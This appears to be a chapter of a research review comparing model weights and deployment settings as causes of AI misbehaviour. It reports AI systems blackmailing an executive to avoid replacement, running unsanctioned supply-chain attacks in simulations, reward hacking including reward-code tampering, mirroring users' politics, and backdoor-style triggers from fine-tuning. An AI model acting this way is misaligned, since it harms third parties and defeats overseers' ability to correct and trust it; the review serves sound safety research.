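The best-known comparison of this kind is Anthropic's experiment with the executive's affair, which Lynch and colleagues ran on 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model could send emails without anyone's approval. In the main version, the system prompt gave the model the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness, and the emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal. The executive planned to replace the model later that day, and the researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

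In "Agentic Misalignment", Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers rewrote it for them, and the rates were then 9% and 1%. Because of the rewrite, those two rates don't show what o3 and o4-mini would have done with the prompt the other models received.

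Lynch and colleagues also varied the pressure on the models. The threat of replacement alone led most of them to blackmail. The researchers tested a goal conflict without that threat in a second scenario, where the model could leak confidential designs to a competitor that shared its goal. The conflict alone led to leaks, but with neither pressure the models almost never leaked anything. In another variant, the instructions explicitly forbade using personal affairs as leverage, which made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it.

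The experiment varies both the model and the setting, so it comes close to filling in the earlier invented table of two models and two prompts. The setting mattered a great deal, since models that leaked under pressure almost never did so without it. The model mattered too, since the same emails produced blackmail in nearly every run of one model and about four-fifths of the runs of another. For the reasons Lewontin gave, neither finding can be used to divide the blame between model and setting. But the results do rule out the strongest version of each view. The failures depend on the setting, because a model can behave well until its job is threatened, and they aren't a quirk of one company's training, because the same setting made models from five or more developers fail.

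The high blackmail rates across developers' models could mean that the scenario would push any competent agent into blackmail, which favours the configuration view. They could also reflect a weakness the models share from training on similar stories, in which cornered characters use whatever secrets they hold. Comparing the tested models can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them had that training.

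### Whether the scenario was contrived

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails put the affair, the replacement and the deadline close together, and left the model few ways to object except blackmail. A model might have treated the affair as a hint about what it was supposed to do.

Anthropic conceded much of this. It said it had deliberately limited the model's options to failure or harm, that putting so many important facts side by side may have affected the results, and that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. But it argued that companies were giving models more autonomy and more access to private information, so developers should look for such failures before the circumstances arose naturally. It also pointed out that many models had acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it.

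Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious exercise. However, the model's own conclusions determined the two groups, so something else in its reasoning could have led it both to believe the situation was real and to blackmail the executive.

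Contrived scenarios are a serious problem for estimating how often models will blackmail people at work. They may be a smaller problem for comparing models, which all read the same text, but that depends on how the experimenters arrived at the text. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out that Lynch and colleagues list adjustments they made to bring out the behaviour, and call the general danger circular analysis. Suppose a researcher keeps editing a scenario that threatens a model with shutdown until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had nothing to do with it. This is because the researcher picked a version in which an unusual combination of details happened to produce a high rate, and almost any change disturbs that combination.

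The same selection can distort a comparison between models. Two models might each fail badly on a different one of twenty versions of a scenario. A researcher who tries the versions on only the first model will stop at the one where it fails 60% of the time, then find that the second model fails on that version 2% of the time. The first model looks thirty times worse. If the researcher had started with the second model, the second would have looked worse.

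### Twelve settings across 23 models

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), designed their study to avoid tuning scenarios to one model's weakness. Misbehaviour was so rare in their first versions that they usually saw none, so they too had to modify their scenarios. But they tried each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of settings, which made such tuning less likely.

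The researchers ran 23 models in 11 environments, some adapted from Anthropic's, and collected more than 600,000 samples. The misbehaviour was mostly milder than blackmail. For example, a model sorting a chief executive's messages might suppress one that recommended discontinuing the AI, or a spam filter might misclassify a security alert. In each environment, the researchers varied 12 factors independently, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether someone threatened to replace the model, and whether the instructions told it to avoid actions people would disapprove of.

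To compare effects across models that misbehave at different rates, they worked with odds. For model M in environment E, they estimated

log odds of misbehaviour = b(M,E) + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where b(M,E) is a starting level specific to that model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%. When the researchers pooled several models, they kept the c terms the same for all of them. In this equation, the weights and any hidden vendor settings determine the starting level, and the scenario moves every model up or down from there by the same factor.

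Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's wishes, telling it to avoid misbehaviour, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Instructions about goals, misbehaviour and independence affected models at every level of capability, so their effects are fairly stable in Woodward's sense. This supports the configuration view, because an operator can expect such an instruction to have a similar effect after switching models.

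The conflict over goals was different because more capable models tended to react to it more strongly, even when the researchers measured the effect in odds. So the setting and the model do interact here, whereas the interaction in the invented example disappeared on the odds scale. Järviniemi and colleagues are cautious about this trend, because individual models varied a good deal around it and comparing models is harder than measuring a factor's effect within one model.

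The study also tested whether misbehaviour looks strategic. A model pursuing its own survival or goals should respond mainly to strategic features of the situation, such as a threat to replace it or a chance that misbehaving would work. Strategic features explained the misbehaviour about as well as non-strategic ones, such as the wording of general instructions or the amount of irrelevant text. The threat to the model was not among the four strongest factors. This weakens the case that the blackmail results show a general survival drive, though the two studies measured different acts at very different levels of pressure.

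### The same scenarios on newer models

Newer models do much better on Anthropic's published scenarios. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested whether a system prompt that made models name the people affected by a decision would improve their ethical reasoning. In the blackmail and espionage scenarios, they found no harmful actions in any of 16 test conditions, so the new prompt could not improve the results.

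The simplest explanation is that developers fixed the problem in training. However, the scenarios were famous and had been public for a year by then, so developers could have trained against them specifically, or the models could have read about them and recognised the executive and his affair. Either would produce the same zeros without reducing a model's tendency to use harmful leverage in an unfamiliar situation. As with other safety training, it is hard to tell whether the tendency has gone or is only masked in the conditions people test. Scenarios that no model could have read would be more informative, and AISI used a new simulation of this sort to compare three OpenAI models.

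### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated network

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI put it and two older models through a simulated cyber test in which the permitted targets did not include outside software projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates at which each model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it slipped malicious code into software that others rely on:

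| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The percentages for Sol and Astra are consistent with 3 and 14 out of 48 runs, though other totals are possible. If each model had 48 runs, the gap would be about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so its test compares the models' weights more directly than most tests of commercial models do. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra had also read a summary of earlier failed attempts, and that in some runs it attacked even though its instructions said there was no internet connection. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.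 When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. If Astra was better at noticing these signs, or was more willing to harm simulated targets, the gap could be smaller or larger on real systems. Results from the live internet also differed sharply between models. In AISI's earlier runs of a single task there, one model accounted for 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions.

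The difference between the models might also reflect ability, since the table counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated company network, in which Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Sol might therefore have tried to attack outside targets more often than the 6.3% figure suggests, and failed. Counting attempts separately from successes would help test this, as would comparing only runs in which each model had found a workable route.

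OpenAI's own tests favoured Astra instead. The company reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions while browsing and doing office work. Astra also did better in OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, mentioned earlier. OpenAI has an interest in its newer model looking safer, but the two sets of results could both be right. Astra may be more careful than Sol in office work and less careful when its job is to break into systems. If so, a firm choosing between them would need results from settings like its own.

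### Six assistants and one user's politics

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six systems in ordinary conversations rather than unusual situations such as blackmail and hacking scenarios. Each system received the same scripts, in which a user made small talk, revealed a political view over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's view varied. He ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and view, 7,500 in all. Two language models scored the answers, and a person checked 700 of the classifications.

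After the conversations about abortion, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, which had not come up before. Only Grok 4.3's answers on guns mirrored the user's stated identity on abortion. The other systems had also inferred the user's general politics, since all of them guessed correctly when asked, but they did not tailor their answers on guns to match.

Grok also stood out on climate change. Its answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical. The scores of four of the other systems barely changed. However, Grok condemned Nazism as firmly as the rest, including to a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. This is some evidence of how Grok 4.3 behaves a year after the MechaHitler posts, although the tests used polite scripts through the API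 and did not reproduce a hostile thread on X.

On the control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every system moved towards the user's opinion. They all therefore tend to agree with users, but they differ in the subjects on which this tendency is restrained. This makes Grok's mirroring of people in July 2025 less surprising, and it becomes more important to know what had normally restrained Grok on serious subjects.

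Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Grok in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Before the 2026 Swedish election, they gave six models 24,717 writing requests each, in Swedish, on 107 policy proposals. Grok 4.3 differed most from the others on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. Because the tasks and the language were different, the wording of one script is unlikely to explain why Grok keeps standing out. But they warn against reading such patterns as a model's underlying ideology, since training, system instructions and safety policies could all produce them. A standing instruction from xAI that applied to every request would affect both the Swedish essays and the American conversations.

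### Two versions of Grok

Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before he tested Grok 4.3. Both versions declined most of the questions. Grok 3 mostly answered liberals, and only when they pressed a second time. It agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives on a scale where 10 means that abortion should be legal in all cases. Grok 4.3 answered more readily but no longer agreed with liberals. Its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how hard they had pressed. Its answers to strong conservatives were still close to their own view, averaging 0.83.

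Reporting only an average would have hidden nearly all of this. With refusals scored at the midpoint, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. However, the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of conversations. Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the abortion questions, and Timoneda's main estimate of how far it mirrored users is based on 122 answers. He did not preregister the February test, and a single language model scored the comparison between versions.

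Timoneda writes that whether xAI intended the change is "not observable from the outside." A shift towards conservatives fits Musk's public statements about what he wanted from Grok, but it could also be a side effect of training for something else. Nor can an outsider tell whether the change was in the weights at all. The two tests fill only two cells of this table:

| | Settings used with Grok 3 | Settings used with Grok 4.3 |
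|---|---|---|
| Grok 3's weights | Tested in February 2026 | Only xAI could test |
| Grok 4.3's weights | Only xAI could test | Tested in July 2026 |

As an invented example, suppose liberals received an average score of 9 in February and 4 in July. If the new weights with the old settings would have scored 4, changing the weights was enough to explain the whole drop. If they would have scored 9, the new weights made no difference under the old settings. If they would have scored 2, xAI's new settings partly offset a larger drop caused by the new weights. What outsiders saw is consistent with all three possibilities. Testing a hundred more topics would give more precise scores for the February and July combinations, but no data on the new weights with the old settings or the old weights with the new settings.

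The same limit applies to every audit of a deployed product, because the company supplies the weights and the hidden settings together. An audit of six companies can test only six pairs of weights and settings, since no outsider can run Grok's weights with Anthropic's settings. Camargo proved that a hidden adjustment can exactly imitate a change in the weights, so better statistics wouldn't help.

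Researchers can partly get around this by using models with open weights. Timoneda ran Google's Gemma, Mistral Small and DeepSeek V4 Flash locally, and Gemma refused all 900 of its abortion questions. No Google filter was involved, so the refusals almost certainly came from the weights, although a user of a finished app could easily have thought a rule in the system prompt caused them. But comparing Gemma with Mistral Small doesn't show what in Gemma's training produced the refusals. To find that out, researchers have to start from the same weights and change one part of the training.

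## Experiments that train a tendency in, and what is seen inside the model

Researchers who train a model themselves know what they taught it. They can give it a tendency, confirm that the tendency doesn't show under ordinary settings, and then search for an instruction that brings it out.

### A planted trait and a prompt that never mentions it

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, invented three characters with two habits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to novel excerpts. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained a model on the mixture by next-token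 prediction, as in pretraining.

This training had almost no visible effect. The trained models never named the acacia as their favourite tree, announced a plan to conquer humanity or told anyone to drop a friend. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked for one of a character's habits, and put questions to the model about the other:

| The prompt asked for | The replies showed | Model without the documents | Model with the documents |
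|---|---|---|---|
| A love of owls | A love of acacia trees | 0% | 56.3% |
| An interest in quantum mechanics | A goal of conquering humanity | 0% | 47.0% |
| A rubber duck's manner | Advice to give up human friends | 0% | 44.7% |

Each figure is an average over three wordings of the prompt, with 100 replies to each wording.

This comes close to a direct demonstration of triggering. The researchers had trained the tendency into the weights, and it was latent because it never showed without the prompt. The owl prompts didn't mention trees, so they can't have supplied the acacia, and they had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. In Woodward's comparison with a radio, the prompt switched on a programme that training had chosen.

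The result may help explain why Grok praised Hitler following prompt lines about bluntness and tone. If training text has linked a manner of speaking with a set of opinions, an instruction that asks only for the manner can also produce the opinions. Nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok's training created such a link.

The experiment does not support the claim that a prompt only triggers what is already there. Neither the documents nor the prompt alone changed anything a user would notice, so the whole effect came from combining them. The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal, in a way an operator would have had no reason to expect. A model told that its "strongest interest" was quantum mechanics announced a plan of conquest in 21% of replies, while one told that it was "deeply fascinated" by the subject did so in 62%.

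Hahm and colleagues also replaced the prompt with further training. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed one of the character's habits, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, the character's other habit then appeared in 49% to 93% of replies. That other habit appeared in at most 10% of replies after similar training on a habit the documents hadn't described, such as a love of eagles or an interest in chemistry. The models had therefore learned a fairly specific link between the character's two habits, rather than a general tendency to behave oddly after any fine-tuning.

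Links could also form a chain. The researchers added documents that connected acacia trees with the city of Gumi. After training on owls, the model named Gumi as its favourite city in every reply, although no document had connected owls with Gumi. This makes it harder to trace harmful behaviour to the training data, because someone who searches for a single text containing both the harmless instruction and the harmful result may find nothing even when the data is responsible.

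The planted traits are much more artificial than anything likely to occur in a commercial model. The researchers had the documents present the links as established facts and specify that beings with no love of owls have no favourite tree. About half of the training mixture, by word count, described the character. Ducky's prompts called the model a "companion", which is close to mentioning friendship, though they had no effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. The experiment shows that ordinary training on text can create a latent tendency, but not how many such tendencies a normal model has.

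The models may have merely learned facts about a character and inferred from the prompt that they should play it. Even so, if a sentence about owls is enough to make a model act on those facts in half of its replies, an operator who wanted only the owls would still get behavior they didn't ask for.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that had security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the assistant didn't warn about them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment because the training examples contained none of this broader misbehaviour.

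In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and also obtained it by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same subjects didn't have this effect.

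Wang and colleagues also got broad misbehaviour from reinforcement learning. They think the training drew on something the model already represented, because a reward score carries much less information than a written example. Some of the models' written reasoning fits this idea. After being rewarded for insecure code, a version of o3-mini sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy persona".

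Betley's team had included a control that kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for an educational purpose. Models trained on this version showed no broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from the context in which the assistant supplied it. A programmer who writes insecure code for a class is helping, even though it would be wrong to slip the same code into a customer's software.

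In another version of the experiment, the misbehaviour appears only when a trigger is present. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose requests contained a special string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code whose requests did not. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when they contained the string, and aligned answers otherwise, so an audit that never included the string would have missed the misalignment. Nothing in the string's meaning calls for hostility to humans, so training must have made it a trigger.

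Someone who wants to hide a tendency can choose such a string deliberately. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can create similar triggers without anyone choosing them. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make money quickly "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned, compared with none without that phrase.

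The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, then asked the resulting models the same general questions with and without a system prompt. Without one, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training examples. When a system prompt told the models to put their answers into a template formatted as Python code, the rates reached 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with 20% insecure code in training.

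A formatting instruction contains no request for harmful answers. If the failures began after someone added the template and stopped after it was removed, an engineer would have good reason to call the template the proximate cause. But the engineer might then wrongly conclude that the weights were sound.

The same cues revealed misalignment that Betley's control had missed. When Dubiński and colleagues added the educational context to the test questions, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" examples became significantly misaligned. Tan and colleagues had found a weaker effect. The sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" drew misaligned answers from such models a small fraction of the time, and none from the model before fine-tuning. Giving the training examples a harmless purpose had kept the misbehaviour out of ordinary conversations, but had also made mentions of that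 purpose a trigger for it.

### Whether later training removes the tendency

Developers who find a fault in a model's weights usually try to correct it with more training. Wang and colleagues reported that this was surprisingly easy for emergent misalignment. After they trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%.

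Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with as many as 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained models could pass the standard tests but were still misaligned when a prompt contained cues from code, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the misalignment.

These results conflict less than they seem. Wang's team measured recovery with general questions, which don't resemble programming tasks, so their tests could have missed a tendency that depends on code-like prompts. But they also retrained one of their models on secure code, the setting in which it had learned to misbehave, while Dubiński's team used general conversation. Wang's team found that the model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one retrained on health advice, so retraining in the original setting may undo more of the damage. Running the Python template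 on Wang's retrained models would test this.

Hahm and colleagues reported a more complete repair, but in an easier case, since their method required knowing the hidden trait in advance. Before fine-tuning their model on owls, they trained it to be less likely to name the acacia in its answers. The preference for acacias then did not appear, and the same method worked for the other two characters. They tested the repair only with fine-tuning as the trigger, so a prompt might still have brought out the trait.

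A fix that works on one set of questions is evidence about the model's behavior on those questions, but a closely related tendency may remain. A tendency should be called "removed" only if testers have at least tried the conditions under which the model learned it.

This also matters for models that nobody deliberately corrupted, because developers train on large mixtures in which a few bad examples lie among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment with the Python template when insecure code made up only 5% of the examples. They acknowledge that their experiments are small and artificial, and a commercial developer's much longer training may dilute such examples further or correct their effects. But in the experiments, dilution alone reduced misbehaviour far more in ordinary conversation than under the cue.

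### When an instruction becomes part of the training

So far the cues have come from the content of the training examples, but a system prompt can also become a cue if the model reads it during training. Tan and colleagues turned this into a technique they call inoculation prompting. They add to every training example an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

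The simplest demonstration used maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learned both habits. When the training examples also carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish," the model learned to write in capitals but answered in English. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but used normal capitalization.

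Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, a training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the model would give a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The push is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training puts less pressure on the model to speak it everywhere.

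For insecure code, the researchers trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models still wrote insecure code, but they almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. Prompts that described the code's flaws also worked, while a similarly worded prompt that left the flaws out did not. So the instruction only works if it explains the bad behaviour.

The trait had not disappeared, however. Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil", and some of it with "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code". The last prompt is an instruction to behave well, so obedience can't explain the result. It resembles the training examples in its subject, writing code, and its form, a short statement about the assistant.

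In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on five sets of bad advice, using the evil-assistant prompt during training. On average, the resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the evil-assistant prompt restored. The 48.1% is limited evidence of a latent tendency, because the prompt openly asks for malice and a model may comply without this training. The milder prompts give stronger evidence, especially the sentence about teaching a cybersecurity class, which had no effect on the model before fine-tuning.

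When a developer trains a model with an instruction in place, the weights change so that the model responds differently to that instruction and similar ones. An operator could then write "You write secure code" in good faith and get a worse result than with no prompt. The operator's sentence would be a cause of the failure, but the developer's choice of training prompts would explain why such a sensible instruction had that effect.

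Even a trivial change to the prompt can affect how a model trained this way behaves. When Tan and colleagues gave the model they had inoculated against Spanish the prompt "You are a helpful assistant," it wrote English in capitals 35% of the time. When they added "Be concise," the figure rose to 75%.

The finding also makes the unpublished history of the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts more important. If xAI had used those instructions, or similar ones, while training the model, bringing them back would have recreated a situation in which the model had learned how to respond, as well as instructing it to use a certain tone. This is speculation about Grok, but xAI could check it from its own records.

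Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation leaves less conditional misalignment when the model is trained on its own answers or when the training examples include written reasoning, though neither change eliminated it. They stress that inoculation can still be worth using, since it greatly reduces misbehaviour in ordinary conversations and often reduces it under the triggers too. A developer who uses it should test the model with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, including ones that say the opposite.

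### Models that learn to cheat in training

Researchers deliberately trained models to write insecure code and poisonous recipes. Developers can create similar tendencies by accident through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that passes a particular set of tests but doesn't solve the programming problem.

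In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that further training on human feedback could leave a model misaligned in some contexts and not in others. The team also tried inoculation, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Anthropic has since used this technique to train its own models. So a company's real training, not just an artificial dataset, can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on the setting.

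Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a more deliberate test. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 flawed environments from its own stock of real environments. These were automated tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. Anthropic's monitoring had caught models cheating in some of them, and its reviewers had found that the rest also allowed cheating.

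Anthropic then put the resulting model through simulated cyber tests in which another language model made up the response to each of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated systems, including some belonging to outside parties. In other tests it tampered with the program that calculated its reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic ran the same cyber simulations on the model from before the extra training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved as much.

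The model differed from its earlier version only in the training on flawed environments, so the training caused the difference in how they behaved in the simulations. The training tasks need not have involved attacking a third party, so the model seems to have learned something general about pursuing a high score.

The evidence is weaker than the description suggests. Anthropic's summary gives no failure rates, and "the same degree" doesn't show how often the other models misbehaved. The company also trained one model on a concentration of 80 known faults, whereas its ordinary training mixes such faults with many sound tasks. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it credits its spring clean-up of training environments with preventing worse behaviour in its products. It doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, or of the incidents that prompted the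 study.

The same document describes a smaller case in which a habit that began with training prompts spread to tasks without them. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed it addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts had mentioned a reviewer, but the model did this even on tasks where the prompt hadn't. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Inoculation, by contrast, had kept a trait tied to its training prompt, at least by default, so a developer can't safely assume either outcome without testing.

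### Finding a direction inside the model

Behaviour under chosen prompts is indirect evidence of what training has done. Researchers with access to the weights can also examine the calculations between input and output. At each layer of the network, a model represents the text it has read so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in this list, with some numbers rising and others falling in set proportions. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the pattern to the activations while it writes. Neither method changes the weights.

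Wang and colleagues found their "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. It represents each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a set of about 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They gave GPT-4o the same questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked 1,000 features whose activity had grown. They then steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

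To interpret these ten features, the researchers read the passages that activated them most. The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others responded to sarcasm or satire. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such personas as different types of people whose behaviour a model learns from its training data.

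Persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025, start from a trait that the researcher has already named. Hahm and colleagues used the method on their models. For each habit they wrote five system prompts that asked for it and five that asked for something contrary, such as a love of eagles instead of owls. They collected replies under both sets and discarded those that didn't follow the prompt. The direction at a given layer is then

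v = (average activations while showing the trait) − (average activations while showing the contrary).

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar subtraction to locate the usual character of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with several prompts for each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activations when answering as itself minus its average activations in the roles it fully adopted. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie towards the assistant end, and ghosts, bards and hermits towards the other.

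### Whether prompts and training move the model the same way

If a prompt and training produce the same behaviour by shifting the model's internal state in the same direction, that would support the idea that the prompt triggers something training has already built. The evidence for this is good, but it is spread across separate results.

Fine-tuning and prompting can both make the toxic persona feature more active. Fine-tuning on bad advice raised its activity in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, by enough to separate those models perfectly from the well-behaved ones. The feature was also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by proposing that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them bad, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens a bad character because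 that makes the answers easier to predict. In the mixture picture, this training would raise the ill-behaved voice's starting share, while a prompt shifts the shares for one conversation.

The persona-vector method depends on prompts to find the direction. Lu and colleagues report that Chen's team found that training also pushes models along such directions, often unexpectedly. In the experiment with the invented characters, a prompt about owls, fine-tuning on owls and steering along the owl direction each brought out the love of acacias, but only in models trained on the documents.

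Lu and colleagues studied the assistant axis by comparing a Gemma model with its base version, which had not yet learned to be an assistant. The main dimensions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two models. Post-training therefore seems to select a place in an existing space of characters more than it creates a new space. Conversations can move the model away from that place. Lu and colleagues saw this most when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, while coding and practical questions kept it close to its usual character.

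Kwon and colleagues looked for a similar overlap in their inoculated models. They compared each model's activations just before it replied to a test prompt with its average activations on the training examples, which had included the evil-assistant prompt. They then ranked the test prompts by this similarity and by how much misalignment each produced. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.89 for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.77 for one with 14 billion. A measure based only on the prompts' wording and meaning gave 0.67 and 0.51. The gap between the two measures was wider on models inoculated against writing in capitals, where similarity of wording was slightly misleading.

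This may help explain how the prompt "You write secure code" can bring back misbehaviour. A prompt that looks harmless to a person may put the model in a state close to the one it was in during training. But Kwon and colleagues caution that their result is a correlation, as they didn't alter the state to see whether the misalignment followed.

### What steering shows

Some of these studies use steering to test whether the features cause the misalignment. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, it became misaligned and acted like a comically evil character. When they subtracted the direction from models that bad training had misaligned, the misalignment fell. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features with similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering with a single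 feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and steering the other way brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that might have produced the features. The search repeatedly turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is consistent with experts' claims that unfiltered web text was to blame for Grok's posts. But the match shows only what sort of text the features correspond to. To show that villain stories created the tendency, researchers would have to train a model without them.

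Lu and colleagues steered their models away from the assistant end of the axis. Modest steering made the models more willing to adopt another role completely, and strong steering often led to a mystical, theatrical style. They also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which limits activations only when they leave a normal range along the axis. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its usual character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this drift and prevented the harmful reply.

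### Why a direction is not yet a disposition

The most impressive steering result also shows the main difficulty with inferring a disposition from a direction inside the model. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, so the direction was present in a model that rarely misbehaved. If its presence proved a disposition to do harm, GPT-4o would have had that disposition before anyone trained it on bad advice, and so, presumably, would any model trained on enough fiction.

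Steering is an even looser standard than asking whether some prompt could draw the behaviour out, because it doesn't depend on what anyone types. Wang and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature, up to the point where 10% of the answers became incoherent, and chatbot users can't make such adjustments. To predict how a model will behave, researchers have to find out how readily ordinary prompts activate the direction, which still requires counting failures under many prompts.

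The toxic persona feature also activates when GPT-4o merely reads the words of an unpleasant character, so it may represent knowledge without a tendency to act on it. Steering partly answers this objection by showing that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the feature caused a particular failure in ordinary use.

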